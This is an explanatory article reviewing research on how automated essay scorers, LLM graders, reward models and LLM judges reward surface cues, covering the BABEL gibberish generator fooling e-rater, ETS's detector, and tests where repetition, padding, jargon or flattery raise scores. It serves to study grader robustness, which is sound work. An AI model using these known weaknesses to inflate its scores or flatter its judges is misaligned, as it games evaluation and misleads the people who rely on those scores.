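BABEL produces about 500 words of gibberish from one to three keywords entered by a user. Cahill and colleagues say it is based on the Dada Engine, a program that generates random text from grammar rules. A rule might build a question from "Why is", a noun, "so", an adjective, "to" and another noun, and the program would pick the nouns and the adjective. One of BABEL's questions was "Why is holiday so boisterous to gluttony?"

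The team based BABEL's design largely on Attali and Burstein's description of e-rater. BABEL's long, rare words raise both of e-rater's word features. Its essays also have no spelling mistakes, a range of sentence patterns, and paragraphs with transitions. Comparing the essays' words with the usual vocabulary of the topic might have lowered their scores, but Cahill and colleagues' list of features for the 2014 e-rater includes neither of the topic features described in 2006.

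Perelman reports high scores from all four engines the team could use: e-rater, LightSide, a classroom version of Vantage's IntelliMetric, and EASE, which MIT developed for the online-course provider edX. Pearson refused him access to its engine. He gives detailed results only for e-rater, which he tested by paying for practice versions of the two GRE essays. Only e-rater scored these practice essays, whereas a real GRE essay would also get a human score.

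The practice site accepted up to 1,000 words, so the team made longer essays by generating two from the same keywords and mixing their paragraphs. E-rater scored 38 essays and gave none of them less than 4 out of 6. Sixteen got a 6, nearly all of them close to the word limit. Perelman, in *BABEL Generator*, a page on his website, also lists the lengths of the lower-scoring essays, which makes a proper comparison possible:

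| Length in words | Essays | Scored 4 | Scored 5 | Scored 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 481–558 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 621–946 | 12 | 0 | 10 | 2 |
| 955–998 | 21 | 0 | 7 | 14 |

The average score rises from 4.2 in the shortest group to 5.7 in the longest. Students who write more may also have more to say, but BABEL's essays are nonsense at every length, and their words are generated in the same way. The table is therefore better evidence than any correlation in student essays that length itself raises e-rater's score. Some of the gain may come through the organisation feature, since extra paragraphs can supply missing parts of the five-paragraph plan. But length doesn't explain why most of the essays of about 500 words got a 4.

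The site refused to score one other BABEL essay, but the advisory objected to its length of 1,071 words.

Good writing can also score badly if it is short. Perelman cites a report by Mark Shermis, a strong advocate of machine scoring, that several early engines gave Lincoln's 271-word Gettysburg Address only 2s and 3s. Those scores aren't clearly wrong, since the speech doesn't answer an essay question, but gibberish did better.

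The two GRE tasks require different skills, since test takers make an argument about a given claim in one and analyze someone else's argument in the other. BABEL's essays averaged 5.4 on the first task and 5.3 on the second, and Perelman concludes that e-rater scores the two almost the same way. The similar averages don't prove this, because two formulas could weight the same features differently and still both give high scores to text designed to do well on all of them.

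### ETS builds a detector

Cahill and colleagues responded by building a detector for BABEL essays. They generated 106,239 BABEL essays on 100 questions from five tasks. Perelman identifies the tasks as the two GRE essays, the two TOEFL essays and, probably, an essay from the Praxis test for teachers. The 2014 version of e-rater gave most of the BABEL essays a 4 or 5 and flagged none of them.

The detector is a random forest, which classifies each essay by a majority vote of decision trees that use its e-rater features. Cahill and colleagues trained it on 165,070 essays, some by BABEL and some by students, and tested it on another 41,260. It classified every test essay correctly, even though they had chosen student essays with e-rater scores similar to those of the BABEL essays.

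BABEL is easy to detect because it overdoes things. For each feature, Cahill and colleagues calculated the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic:

D = the largest value of |F(x) − G(x)|

Here F(x) is the share of BABEL essays with a value of x or less, and G(x) is the same for student essays. D is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. For vocabulary, D was 1.00 in all five tasks. E-rater's weighted sum keeps rising as words get rarer, even beyond the range of real student essays, whereas the detector can use such extreme values to flag an essay.

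This also limits what we can conclude about ordinary grading from BABEL's scores. Surface features are enough for a high score, but a student whose vocabulary is in the normal range would gain less from vocabulary than BABEL does.

The detector seems safe for sincere writers. Cahill and colleagues ran it on 434,656 real test essays. They report 76 flagged essays in their abstract, but their breakdown by task adds up to 90, or about one essay in 4,800. The figure of 76 is for one TOEFL task. Human raters had judged 58 of the 90 unscorable and given 31 a score of 1 and the remaining one a 2. On a high-stakes test, a flagged essay would go to another person, so a mistaken flag would not automatically lower the student's score.

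Flagging an essay doesn't change its e-rater score. The 2016 version of e-rater, which had new features for coherence, grammar and the use of sources, gave BABEL essays somewhat lower scores on both GRE tasks and the TOEFL opinion task. Scores barely changed on the teachers' test. They didn't change at all on the other TOEFL task, which asks students to compare two sources and was the only one to use the new source feature. Cahill and colleagues acknowledge that the scores were "still much higher than deserved". Perelman estimates from their charts that about three-quarters of the essays for the teachers' test and nearly all of the source comparisons scored 5.

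The new coherence feature may have helped little because it relies partly on transition cues, which BABEL supplies. The feature's D was only 0.22 on the GRE analysis task, so gibberish and students' work looked much alike on this measure.

### Would the detector catch a coached student?

Perelman replies that the detector solves a problem that doesn't exist, because no student could run BABEL during an exam. Cahill and colleagues also say that a student is unlikely to produce such text. Perelman worries about students whose coaches teach them to use BABEL's devices in sincere essays. These students could pad their sentences, memorise rare words, or use redundant pairs such as "undoubtedly and indubitably".

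He is probably right that the detector would miss them, since a few such devices would leave most features within the normal range. It is less clear how much these students would gain. Cahill and colleagues report that 80% to 90% of e-rater's scores did not change in Bejar and colleagues' word-substitution test. If these were whole-number scores, an average gain of 0.15 points could produce this result by pushing about 15% of essays over a rounding boundary. Padding would probably raise scores more, given how much length helped BABEL.

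A detector could also look for a lack of meaning instead of extreme vocabulary. Cahill and colleagues point out that "Why is holiday so rowdy to greed?" makes no more sense than the original, although its words are more common. They tried a measure of cohesion that represents each word as a list of 300 numbers, called a vector. Words that appear in similar contexts have similar vectors. The measure is

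cohesion = the average of cos(v(i), v(j)) over all pairs of content words

where v(i) and v(j) are the vectors of two words. BABEL essays averaged 0.092 to 0.096, depending on the task, and student essays averaged 0.103 to 0.135. The two groups hardly overlapped on four tasks, but they overlapped considerably on the TOEFL source comparison.

Cohesion measures whether words belong to the same subject, not whether they make sense together. The average doesn't depend on word order, so "The bank lends money to the student" and "The money lends student to the bank" have the same cohesion. A memorised list of words related to the topic could therefore pass this test too.

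### Neural engines and damaged essays

Neural engines also have trouble detecting when an essay stops making sense. In *Evaluation Toolkit For Robustness Testing Of Automatic Essay Scoring Systems*, Kabra, Bhatia and colleagues (2020) tested four recent neural engines and EASE, which BABEL had fooled. They added song lyrics, false statements or unrelated lines from Wikipedia to high-school students' essays. In other versions, they deleted sentences or introduced bad grammar. The changes affected up to 25% of an essay's length.

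On a ten-point scale, the automated scores fell by no more than 2 points in some tests and rose by 1 in others. Adding unrelated material raised them on average. Human raters lowered their scores by about 3 to 4 points.

A teacher would probably react less harshly than the raters in the human comparison. The raters knew the original essay's score when they marked the altered version, which would have encouraged them to look for damage and deduct points. When a quarter of an essay is song lyrics, the rest may still make a decent argument, so a small deduction could be fair, but a higher score is much harder to justify.

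The researchers who built one of the neural engines had tried to make it resist shuffled paragraphs and off-topic essays, but Kabra and colleagues conclude that none of the five engines withstood their tests. Defences against known tricks, including the BABEL detector, may not protect an engine from new ones.

Developers can easily overlook this weakness, because they usually judge an engine by how well it agrees with human raters on ordinary essays. A common measure is quadratic weighted kappa:

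kappa = 1 − (average squared gap between engine and human scores) / (average squared gap expected by chance)

An engine that accepted every nonsense essay would have almost the same kappa as one that rejected them all. Suppose the engine's scores and the human scores have the same average and a standard deviation of 1.31, the figure for human scores in Attali and Burstein's data. The average squared gap expected by chance is then 2 × 1.31², or about 3.4. If 90 of 434,656 essays are nonsense and the engine scores each of them 4 points too high, the average squared gap rises by 90 × 16 / 434,656, or 0.0033, and kappa falls by only 0.001.

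### Do language models fall for literary nonsense?

Christoph Heilig of Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich asked OpenAI's models to rate short texts out of 10 for literary quality, according to *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm* (2026), an AFP report in The Star. He began with a plain text in which a man walks down a street in the rain and sees a surveillance camera. He then made it increasingly far-fetched by adding references to the body, film-noir atmosphere and technical jargon. The most extreme versions were almost pure nonsense, with phrases such as "eschaton pooling in existential void".

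The models consistently rated nonsense higher, even when Heilig switched on their reasoning features. He tested versions from GPT-5, released in August 2025, to GPT-5.4, the latest at the time of the March 2026 report. The research had not yet been peer reviewed, and no one appears to have independently replicated it on these models or the newer ones that have replaced them.

Style is part of literary quality, and a strange sentence may be a deliberate experiment, so a high rating isn't as clear a mistake as giving BABEL a 6 for its argument. The report includes no human ratings for comparison. Henry Shevlin of the University of Cambridge, who was not involved in the research, told AFP that the effect may not be so different in people.

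Heilig also added nonsense to arguments and asked the models to evaluate them, a task closer to grading an essay. The nonsense changed the evaluations, but it could make them better or worse, so it wasn't a reliable way to raise the score.

After Heilig published a similar experiment in August 2025, he noticed GPT calling some of his test phrases a "literary experiment". He took this as a sign that OpenAI had modified the chatbot to recognise them. His published examples could also have entered the training data by accident. In either case, testing whether a model still rates nonsense highly would require new phrases, because reusing the old ones would show only whether it recognises the test.

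Language models may still be able to recognise good writing, despite the results for nonsense. In *What is Good?*, Moëll (2026) gave a DeepSeek reasoning model 30 real texts, ranging from canonical literature to anonymous forum posts. The model placed 79.3% of them in the correct one of six quality levels, averaged over five runs, compared with about 17% expected from guessing. However, it may have recognised famous works from its training, and forum posts differ from literature in style as well as quality, so its accuracy may depend partly on surface features.

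In its reasoning, the model gave intention more weight than correctness. If the GPT models do something similar, they may rate nonsense highly because its oddness looks deliberate. This is only a guess, because Moëll and Heilig tested models from different companies.

Heilig's comparison could understate how much these models reward style. If a model gives the plain text a 4 and the ornate nonsense a 6, it may have added 2 points for style and deducted nothing for the lost meaning, or added 5 for style and deducted 3 for the nonsense. In the second case, an ornate text that made sense would get a 9. To tell these cases apart, a researcher would also need ratings for ornate text that makes sense and for plain nonsense, such as "The street walked down the camera."

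## Which cues sway language models that grade student essays?

Marks from language models follow an essay's vocabulary, sentence structure and errors more closely than human marks do. Copying the whole essay twice raises its score from one kind of language-model grader but slightly lowers its score from another.

The results depend partly on how someone turns a language model into a grader. Developers can fine-tune a small model, adjusting it on thousands of scored essays until its scores match the human ones. A developer or teacher can also prompt a large model for a mark, with or without a rubric. A hybrid uses a large model to pick out features of the text and a formula with fitted weights to turn them into a score.

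*Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 65 studies and found generally moderate to good agreement. Agreement alone doesn't show which cues a model relies on.

### Undergraduate assignments at three universities

*Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues, 2026) compared the cues behind human and machine marks. The researchers collected 761 psychology assignments that staff at Cambridge, Manchester Metropolitan and Nottingham universities had already marked as part of students' degrees. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash marked the same work from a prompt, without examples of marked assignments. The researchers used 153 assignments to choose the best prompt for each model and reported results on the other 608.

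Researchers measured 33 surface features of each assignment, including word count, rare words, readability, sentence length, connectives and spelling errors. Human marks correlated reliably with five of them: rare words, two readability measures, grammar errors and spelling errors. A weighted average of the three models' marks correlated reliably with 20, always in the same direction as the human marks. The statistical test was strict, and a correlation had to reach roughly .15 to count as reliable, so some of the other 28 features may have been weakly linked to human marks.

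Many of the features overlap, so the researchers condensed them into six components and used these and the university to predict the marks. These predictors explained 11.1% of the variation in human marks and 38.5% of the variation in the averaged machine marks. Averaging makes marks easier to predict because it evens out peculiarities in each model's marking, but the predictors still explained 32.0% to 36.5% of the variation for individual models.

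### Does this mean that the models reward polish too much?

These percentages don't show that the models gave more marks for surface features, because each is a share of a different total. The published averages and spreads imply a standard deviation of about 10.2 points out of 100 for human marks and about 5.8 for the averaged machine marks. The table uses the regression results to show how many points the predicted mark changes when one of the three main components rises by one standard deviation. This assumes that the researchers scaled the components in the usual way.

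| Component | Human marks | Averaged machine marks |
|---|---|---|
| Length and information density | +2.3 | +1.9 |
| Richness of vocabulary | +1.6 | +2.1 |
| Sentence complexity and readability | 0.0 | +0.9 |

By the same calculation, all six components together produce a standard deviation of about 3 points in both sets of marks. As a share of the total variation, that is

(3 / 10.2)² = 9% for human marks

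(3 / 5.8)² = 27% for machine marks

Differences between the universities' average marks account for the rest of the 11.1% and 38.5%. The models therefore gave about as many points for surface features as people did, but other factors, which could include the quality of the argument, affected the models' marks less than people's.

A gain of 2 points still matters to students, because it moves an assignment further up the ranking when marks are close together. It would matter more if a university stretched the machine marks to match the spread of human ones. Corsi and colleagues calculate that this would multiply the differences between marks by 1.4 to 2.1, and the credit for surface features would grow by the same factor.

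Inconsistent marking also makes human marks harder to predict from any feature. Each assignment had only one human mark, and in earlier studies the correlation between two university markers was sometimes as low as .47. If it were .47 here, the features and the university would explain 11.1% / .47, or about 24%, of the variation in human marks free of random error. That is still below the figure for any of the three models, so inconsistent marking could explain part of the gap but probably not all.

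Some credit for surface features is legitimate. All three universities include style, structure and presentation in their marking criteria, and a student who has read more may use more technical terms and write more. Because the researchers didn't alter any assignments, their results can't show whether adding rare words or longer sentences would raise a mark.

Sentence complexity and readability is the clearest candidate for a cue that only the models reward. Its effect is small, and the estimate for human graders is uncertain enough that they might reward it almost as much as the models do.

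The results also varied between universities. Machine marks had the stronger correlation for 29 of the 33 features at Manchester Metropolitan and 27 at Cambridge, but for only 14 at Nottingham. These models' heavier dependence on surface features is therefore not fixed.

In the main test, Claude and Gemini worked without a rubric, and GPT had only a short description of each grade. Giving the models each university's full rubric didn't bring any model's marks closer to the human ones, and it made Gemini's less accurate. The researchers didn't report whether the full rubrics changed how much the models relied on surface features.

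### Grammar and vocabulary in school essays

A 2026 conference paper, *Divergent Preferences Between Human Raters and Large Language Models*, compared how human raters and Alibaba's language model Qwen weighted 16 features of 505 English essays by Chinese high-school pupils. Qwen's overall scores were highly consistent with the human raters' scores, but it gave more weight to accurate grammar, sophisticated vocabulary and complex sentences, especially in high-scoring essays. Human raters tolerated minor errors and emphasised content and visual presentation.

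In Qwen's scores, complex vocabulary also offset grammar and spelling errors, as it can in e-rater's weighted sum. This trade-off is reasonable in a test of English, unless the rare words are themselves errors.

The human raters also responded to a surface cue, "visual presentation." If this refers to handwriting or neatness, it has little to do with command of English, and Qwen could not have rewarded it in typed text. Some of the difference between Qwen and the human raters may therefore reflect human bias.

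Language models can also grade grammar much more harshly than people do. Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026), in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, tested several versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS, which are older, downloadable models. One collection contained 6,482 essays by pupils learning English, which people had scored from 1 to 5 on six qualities. On average, the version of Llama that agreed best with the human graders scored grammar 1.04 points lower than they did, but cohesion only 0.12 points lower. Its agreement with them, measured by quadratic weighted kappa, was .20 for grammar and .57 for cohesion.

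Kucia and colleagues take this as a sign that the model focuses heavily on correctness. But a model that takes one point off every pupil's grammar score is strict without making grammar count for more in the ranking. The low kappa comes mostly from this strictness, as the following formula shows:

kappa = 2 × r × s₁ × s₂ / (s₁² + s₂² + d²)

Here r is the correlation between the model's scores and the human ones, s₁ and s₂ are their standard deviations, and d is the difference between their averages. For grammar, the standard deviations were 0.54 and 0.69 and d was 1.04, so a kappa of .20 implies a correlation of about .50, not far below the .58 for cohesion. Adding 1.04 points to every grammar score would raise kappa to about .49 without changing the pupils' ranking.

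The model may have graded strictly because it applied the wrong standard. Nothing in the prompt indicated that the writers were learning English, and Kucia and colleagues suggest that the model may have compared them with an ideal native speaker. Human raters often make allowances for learners, though whether they should depends on what the test is for.

Prompted models sometimes give less credit for length than people do. In Kucia and colleagues' data, the length of persuasive essays by American pupils correlated at .71 with human scores and .47 with Llama's. For the English learners, the correlation was higher with Llama's scores (.33) than with human scores (.18). In a third collection, of essays by students of English as a foreign language, the two correlations were almost equal.

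*LLMs Do Not Grade Essays Like Humans* (Mathew, Taher and colleagues, 2026) reports results that fit those for American pupils. Compared with human raters, GPT and Llama models gave higher scores to short or underdeveloped essays and lower scores to longer essays with minor errors. A model that penalizes each error heavily might mark down a long essay because it contains more errors, even if it has no more per hundred words. But neither study changed the length of an essay, so short essays may have gained for some other reason.

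### Repeating an essay to a fine-tuned scorer

In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness in LLM based Automated Essay Scoring*, Ravindran and Choi (2025) altered essays in a preliminary study at ETS to see what would raise the score. They fine-tuned DeBERTa, a small language model from Microsoft, on 15,528 essays by American pupils in grades 6 to 12, then tested it on another 10,356. Its scores agreed closely with human scores (kappa = .87). The table shows how each change affected the average score, on a scale from 1 to 6.

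| Change to the essay | Average change in score |
|---|---|
| Ten words typical of high-scoring essays added at the end | −0.09 |
| Ten words typical of low-scoring essays added at the end | −0.13 |
| Three impressive but empty sentences added at the end | −0.05 |
| Essay repeated once | +0.93 |
| Essay repeated twice | +1.28 |
| Paragraphs shuffled | −0.06 |
| Words shuffled | −2.10 |

The words from high-scoring essays, such as "dependence" and "theatre", lowered scores. Many of the words from low-scoring essays were misspelled, but they lowered scores by only 0.04 points more. The empty sentences also didn't raise scores, although they included "Consequently" and phrases such as "layered intentionality", much like those in the nonsense that had fooled other graders.

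This doesn't show that the model ignores vocabulary, because a list of unconnected words at the end of an essay is easy to tell from the same words used sensibly in an argument. A more direct test would replace ordinary words with rarer ones throughout the essay, as ETS did with e-rater.

Repeating the essay was much more effective. Nearly 80% of the essays gained at least one point when the text appeared twice. Essays with a human score of 3 gained about 1 point on average from one extra copy and 1.5 from two. The best essays gained less, perhaps because they were already near the top of the scale.

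The model probably learned that longer essays tend to get higher scores, and few if any of its training essays would have contained a complete second copy of the text. A repeated essay also stays on topic and reads normally from one sentence to the next, unlike a list of added words. Ravindran and Choi didn't ask people to score the altered essays, but no reasonable marking scheme would reward a pupil for writing the same argument twice.

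Shuffling an essay's words lowered the model's score by 2.10 points on average, so the model wasn't simply counting words. Shuffling the paragraphs hardly changed the score. The model may ignore how an argument develops, but the shuffle split essays only at line breaks, so it left single-paragraph essays unchanged.

A simple check like e-rater's could catch exact repetition, but a pupil who makes the same point three times in different words would be harder to catch. The pupil's essay might get the same reward for length, although the study didn't test this.

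### A hybrid that mostly ignored padding and polish

*Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?* (Walsh and Ivan, 2026) found that repetition had the opposite effect on a hybrid scorer. The scorer marks a situational judgement test, which asks students how they would handle a difficult situation, such as a dispute between friends leading a group project. One of OpenAI's GPT-5 models detects signs of skills such as collaboration, and a regression combines these into a score from 1 to 5. The researchers altered 545 student answers in several ways and scored them again.

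| Change to the answer | Average score (originally 3.11) |
|---|---|
| Whole answer repeated | 2.82 |
| Sentence added naming the skill being tested | 3.09 |
| Description of the situation added | 3.12 |
| Stock sentence about being respectful added | 3.28 |
| Answer matched with another question on the same skill | 2.38 |
| Answer matched with a question on a different skill | 1.69 |

Restating the situation made answers 77% longer but barely changed the score. The stock sentence, which promised a "respectful, non-confrontational, and non-judgmental" approach, raised the average score by 0.17 points. It also reduced the spread of scores more than the other additions did, so weak answers probably gained the most. Unlike most shell language, the sentence contains some relevant content.

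Off-topic answers lost much more. When the answer was matched with a question on a different skill, 35% got the lowest possible score, compared with 3.7% of the original answers. The penalty was smaller when both questions tested the same skill, so a prepared answer about collaboration might still earn partial credit on another question about collaboration.

Spelling and difficult words made little difference to the scores. Randomly altering 30% of the characters lowered the average score by only 0.13. Walsh and Ivan also had a language model rewrite the answers at different reading levels. As the average level rose from grade 3.2 to grade 13.2, the average score rose from 2.89 to 3.22. Some of that increase may reflect content lost from the simplest versions, which were also the shortest.

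This is good evidence that a language-model scorer can largely ignore surface features, although both researchers work for the company that runs the test and no human raters scored the altered answers. Still, a reader seems to have little reason to raise the score of an answer that merely repeats the question.

### Why did the two scorers react differently to repetition?

The task, the rubric and the architecture all differed. Answers to the situational judgement test averaged 54 words, and students could give a good response in a few sentences. The test also doesn't assess spelling, grammar or organisation. A scorer for school essays has to give some credit for good writing, so it is harder for it to ignore surface features without also ignoring part of what it is meant to measure.

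The hybrid also limits what can affect the score. Suppose it gives one point if an answer proposes a way to settle a disagreement and another if the answer considers both people's concerns. An answer that does both gets 2 points, and repeating the same content adds nothing. DeBERTa received no such list of criteria, so it could learn to use any feature that helped predict the human scores, including length.

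No study has changed these three things one at a time, so we can't tell which matters most. The models also differed greatly in ability, and a GPT-5 model may be better at detecting repetition.

A hybrid system can use surface features deliberately. *Improve LLM-based Automatic Essay Scoring with Linguistic Features* (2025) describes one that puts counts of words, unique words and long words into a language model's prompt, because such counts correlate strongly with essay scores. This could bring the model's scores closer to human ones, but it could also make the model rely more on cues that students can copy. In one study that Corsi and colleagues cite, adding linguistic features raised a GPT model's kappa on TOEFL essays from .39 to .62.

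### When the rubric rewards polish

People grading with a rubric can also reward polish. In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (Park and Han, 2026), three undergraduates majoring in Korean language and literature used a 100-point rubric with 16 criteria to score six essays by Korean school students and 24 by language models. The language models' essays averaged 71.8 points and the students' essays averaged 53.4.

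Spelling and suitably formal language accounted for 8.19 points, or 44.7%, of the machine-written essays' lead over the students' essays. Every machine-written essay got full marks for spelling from all three readers, and nearly all got full marks for formality. The students scored 3.06 points higher on original content and 1.18 points higher on natural Korean phrasing, although the readers often disagreed about both.

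The rubric's scoring rules help explain why spelling mattered so much. An essay got 10 points if errors made up less than 1% of its words, 5 points if they made up between 1% and 3%, and none at 3% or more. A 500-word essay would therefore lose all 10 points if its errors rose from 4 to 15, which is twice the 5 points available for handling counterarguments.

Half of the rubric's points were for expression, compared with 10 out of 45 in the national framework from which the researchers adapted it. A language model that applied this rubric perfectly would also reward clean spelling heavily, and any fault would lie in the rubric. Even if clean spelling is part of the quality being measured, it may not deserve so many points.

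Without the two criteria for spelling and formality, the machine-written essays would still lead by 10.16 points out of 85, partly because they had more complete paragraphs and more evidence. Those two criteria account for 44.7% of the lead after subtracting the criteria on which students did better, and 35% of all the points that favoured the machine-written essays.

The sample is too small to show how students and language models compare in general. The readers also helped write the rubric after learning which essays in an earlier batch came from machines, and they guessed each essay's source while scoring it. Park and Han therefore can't separate the readers' opinions of the writing from their suspicions about who wrote it.

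### Do headings and bullet points raise an essay's mark?

No published test appears to compare the marks a language model gives the same student essay with and without markdown. None of Corsi and colleagues' 33 features covers headings, lists or bold type. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026), a study of Estonian exam essays, uses the number and length of paragraphs as features related to structure and formatting, but these don't capture headings or bullet points.

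Many LLM judges give higher scores to chatbot answers that use markdown, but they may not do the same for essays. When a prompt asks for an essay mark, a model could penalise bullet points as a departure from continuous prose.

The university assignments offer weak evidence against a large bonus for headings. At Manchester Metropolitan, the averaged machine marks were 6.0 points below the human marks for research reports but only 1.4 points below for coursework essays. If headings earned a large bonus, the gap would probably be smaller for reports, which normally have them. But reports also contain methods and statistics, and the models may have marked those more harshly. A fairer test would add headings to some essays and remove them from some reports, leaving the wording unchanged.

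## Why do some cues work on both kinds of grader?

Few cues clearly work on both. Length is the only one that experiments have shown to raise scores from both essay engines and preference models. For each cue, the table gives the best evidence that more of it goes with, or produces, a higher score.

| Cue | Essay engines such as e-rater | Reward models and LLM judges |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Shown by experiment | Shown by experiment |
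| Rare words or jargon | Shown by experiment | Shown by correlation |
| Connectives | Shown by correlation | Untested |
| Fixed essay plan | Shown by correlation | Untested |
| Markdown | Not applicable | Shown by experiment |
| Confident tone | Not applicable | Shown by experiment |
| Flattery | Not applicable | Shown by experiment |

Some of these effects are small or vary between models. Swapping in rare words raised e-rater scores only slightly, and adding jargon didn't raise reward model scores on average, although language models do tend to give higher marks to papers and student assignments with harder vocabulary. Several recent LLM judges give padded text lower scores. Confident text scores higher mostly because graders penalize hedging, and the flattery effect appears in LLM judges, not reward models.

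Markdown, confidence and flattery don't apply to essay engines because of how exams work and what the engines measure. Exam essays are normally plain text, with no headers or bold type to count. Candidates also aren't answering a reader who has stated a view, so they can't flatter the reader by agreeing.

A grader might reward a cue for five plausible reasons. It may have learned to do so from human labels, training may have exaggerated a slight preference, its designers may have chosen the cue, the cue may help readers, or language models may favour text like their own. More than one of these can be true, but none accounts for every cue.

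### Did the graders learn the cues from people?

If graders learn their preferences from people, then the more people favoured a feature in the training data, the more the graders should reward it. E-rater's treatment of length fits this well, since human raters give longer essays higher marks and the engine's weights come from those marks.

Reward models fit this explanation less well. In the training data that Bharadwaj and colleagues examined, the labels favoured the structured response 65.5% of the time and the one with jargon 54.4% of the time. The reward models did favour structure much more than jargon. But since the labels slightly favoured jargon, the models should have slightly favoured it too, and they didn't.

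Length and vagueness are harder to explain. In the counterfactual test, the models chose the longer version and the vaguer version about 60% of the time, while readers mostly rejected them. The two cues' correlations with the training labels were about the same as with those readers' choices, so the labels don't obviously explain why the models favored either cue.

Most of the labels didn't come from people, either. Bharadwaj and colleagues describe them as human choices, but Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Skywork-Reward*, list who or what labelled each part of the collection:

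| Source of the label | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM, another reward model | 59,539 | 73% |
| People | 13,930 | 17% |
| GPT-4 | 8,504 | 10% |

These figures are for the first release. Bharadwaj and colleagues used the second, so the shares may differ somewhat. Even the human share overstates how much people judged the writing. In 6,709 of those pairs, the better response is the one that refuses a harmful request or complies with a harmless one. Only 7,221 pairs, 9% of the total, reflect people's ratings of helpfulness.

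The 65.5% therefore mainly reflects ArmoRM's preferences, so it is weak evidence about readers. People could still be the original source of those preferences, if ArmoRM learned them from human labels. The subject matter may also have contributed, because half of the pairs that ArmoRM labelled were mathematics questions, which often suit numbered steps.

The way the pairs were built would also have strengthened ArmoRM's preferences. ArmoRM scored five responses to each question, and the highest and lowest became the "better" and "worse" response. If scores follow a bell curve, the best and worst of five are 2.33 standard deviations apart on average, compared with 1.13 for two random responses. Any cue that rises steadily with ArmoRM's score would therefore differ about twice as much in these pairs as in random ones.

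### Does training exaggerate a slight preference?

Amplification means that a grader relies on a cue more than its training labels justify. It should strengthen a preference without reversing it.

Bharadwaj and colleagues measured how strongly each cue correlated with choices on the counterfactual pairs. The average correlation was +0.36 for a reward model's choices and −0.12 for people's. They conclude that the cues were nearly three times as predictive of the models' choices as of people's, but this comparison leaves out the signs. The model tended to choose the version with more of the cue, while people tended to choose the version with less. Amplifying these readers' preferences would turn a mild dislike into a strong one, so it can't explain the average result. Amplification remains a good explanation for the models' preference for structure, which also appeared in the labels and in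 the readers' choices.

Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) provide better evidence in *What do Reward Models Memorize?* They trained small reward models on two collections, PRISM and Community, which together have about 195,000 pairs of responses. The preferences came from people comparing responses in their own conversations.

The researchers wanted to know which choices a reward model can predict from general rules and which it has to memorise. For each collection, they trained the same model 25 times on different subsets of the data. Each pair was in the training data 20 times and absent five times. They then calculated

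memorisation = average P(right choice | pair in training data) − average P(right choice | pair absent)

Suppose a model gives the user's preferred response a probability of 90% after training on that pair and 40% without it. The memorisation score is the difference, 0.5, so the model has learned this particular answer rather than a rule that leads to it. If the probabilities are 95% and 90%, the score is 0.05, and a general rule was nearly enough.

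The models predicted preferences well on unseen pairs when the user had preferred the longer or more complex response. They had to memorise many of the pairs in which the user preferred a shorter response, which in PRISM was sometimes a single word. They also readily predicted a preference for responses that did what the user asked, but had to memorise cases where the user preferred a refusal.

A model can keep a crude rule by memorising the exceptions. If users prefer the longer response in 60 of 100 pairs, a model can learn to choose the longer one, memorise the other 40 pairs and get all 100 right. It has no memorised exceptions for new pairs, so it chooses the longer response.

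Flattery didn't follow this pattern. The measures of sycophancy made little difference overall. When only the preferred response accepted the user's framing without question, the models did worse on unseen pairs, so they hadn't learned a general rule favouring such agreement. This fits the earlier finding that reward models chose flattering answers slightly less often than people did, but it doesn't explain why LLM judges strongly preferred flattery.

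The models also learned shortcuts that had little to do with any cue in the table. PRISM has responses from 21 chatbots, and the strongest predictor of memorisation was which chatbot wrote the response. The models learned to reward the style of chatbots that users generally liked, and they had to memorise the cases where users preferred a less popular chatbot's response. In Community, they memorised preferences from users who joined in a second wave of recruitment.

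Verhoeven and colleagues argue that a good reward model would memorise difficult, close comparisons and use general rules for the obvious ones. The pairs their models memorised were mostly ones in which the user had strongly preferred one response. But they left each pair out only five times, so the scores for individual pairs are noisy, and they describe their results as associations, not causes. Their models were also small, although a reduced version of the study with a larger model led to the same conclusions.

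### Did designers or readers want these cues?

If designers are responsible for which cues an engine rewards, changing its list of features should change those cues. That is largely true of e-rater. The 1998 prototype counted connectives, but the later version doesn't. It rewards rare words and a five-part plan because ETS decided to measure them.

Design doesn't explain why length raises scores, though. E-rater's designers tried to keep length out, but the engine still measured it indirectly through the number of elements in an essay and their average size. Reward models have no list of features, so a designer's choice can't directly explain why markdown or vagueness raises the scores they give.

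The developers of a reward model choose its training data, but that gives them less control. The collection by Liu and colleagues includes 8,504 pairs intended to counter known faults, such as favouring longer responses. The rejected responses in these pairs look well written but contain specific errors. The reward models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested were trained on this collection but still favoured length more than readers did. They might have favoured it even more without these pairs.

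A cue may also earn credit because it helps people read. If so, people should prefer a text with the cue to the same text without it. They preferred added structure, but not added length, jargon or vagueness. This explanation may fit natural length better than padding, since a student who writes more may give a second reason or an example. A grader that has learned to reward length will give credit for both.

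### Do language models favour text like their own?

A preference for familiar text should make LLM judges favour machine-written text. The simulated peer review fits this, because the DeepSeek model that scored the papers had also supplied the ideas for the machine-written ones. A grader that does not generate text should have no such preference.

E-rater also favours machine-written essays, although it doesn't generate text itself. In *AI-assisted Writing*, Hao (2026), a research director at ETS, describes a study of human-written and AI-written GRE essays in which e-rater gave the AI essays higher scores than trained human raters did. The AI essays did better than the human ones on language features even when their ideas were fairly limited. Hao attributes the gap to e-rater's training on human-written essays, in which good grammar and organisation usually went with good reasoning, whereas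 AI can produce the grammar and organisation without the reasoning.

An LLM judge could favour AI essays for the same reason, without recognising its own writing. A researcher would need human and AI essays that match on grammar, vocabulary, structure and length to separate the two explanations.

GPT-4o wrote both versions of every answer in the counterfactual pairs from Bharadwaj and colleagues, so a preference for GPT-4o's writing can't explain why a judge chose one version over the other. The version with more of a cue might still be closer to how chatbots usually write, and judges might prefer it for that reason. But GPT-4o was the most neutral of the five judges in Soumik's test of markdown, a format that chatbots use heavily.

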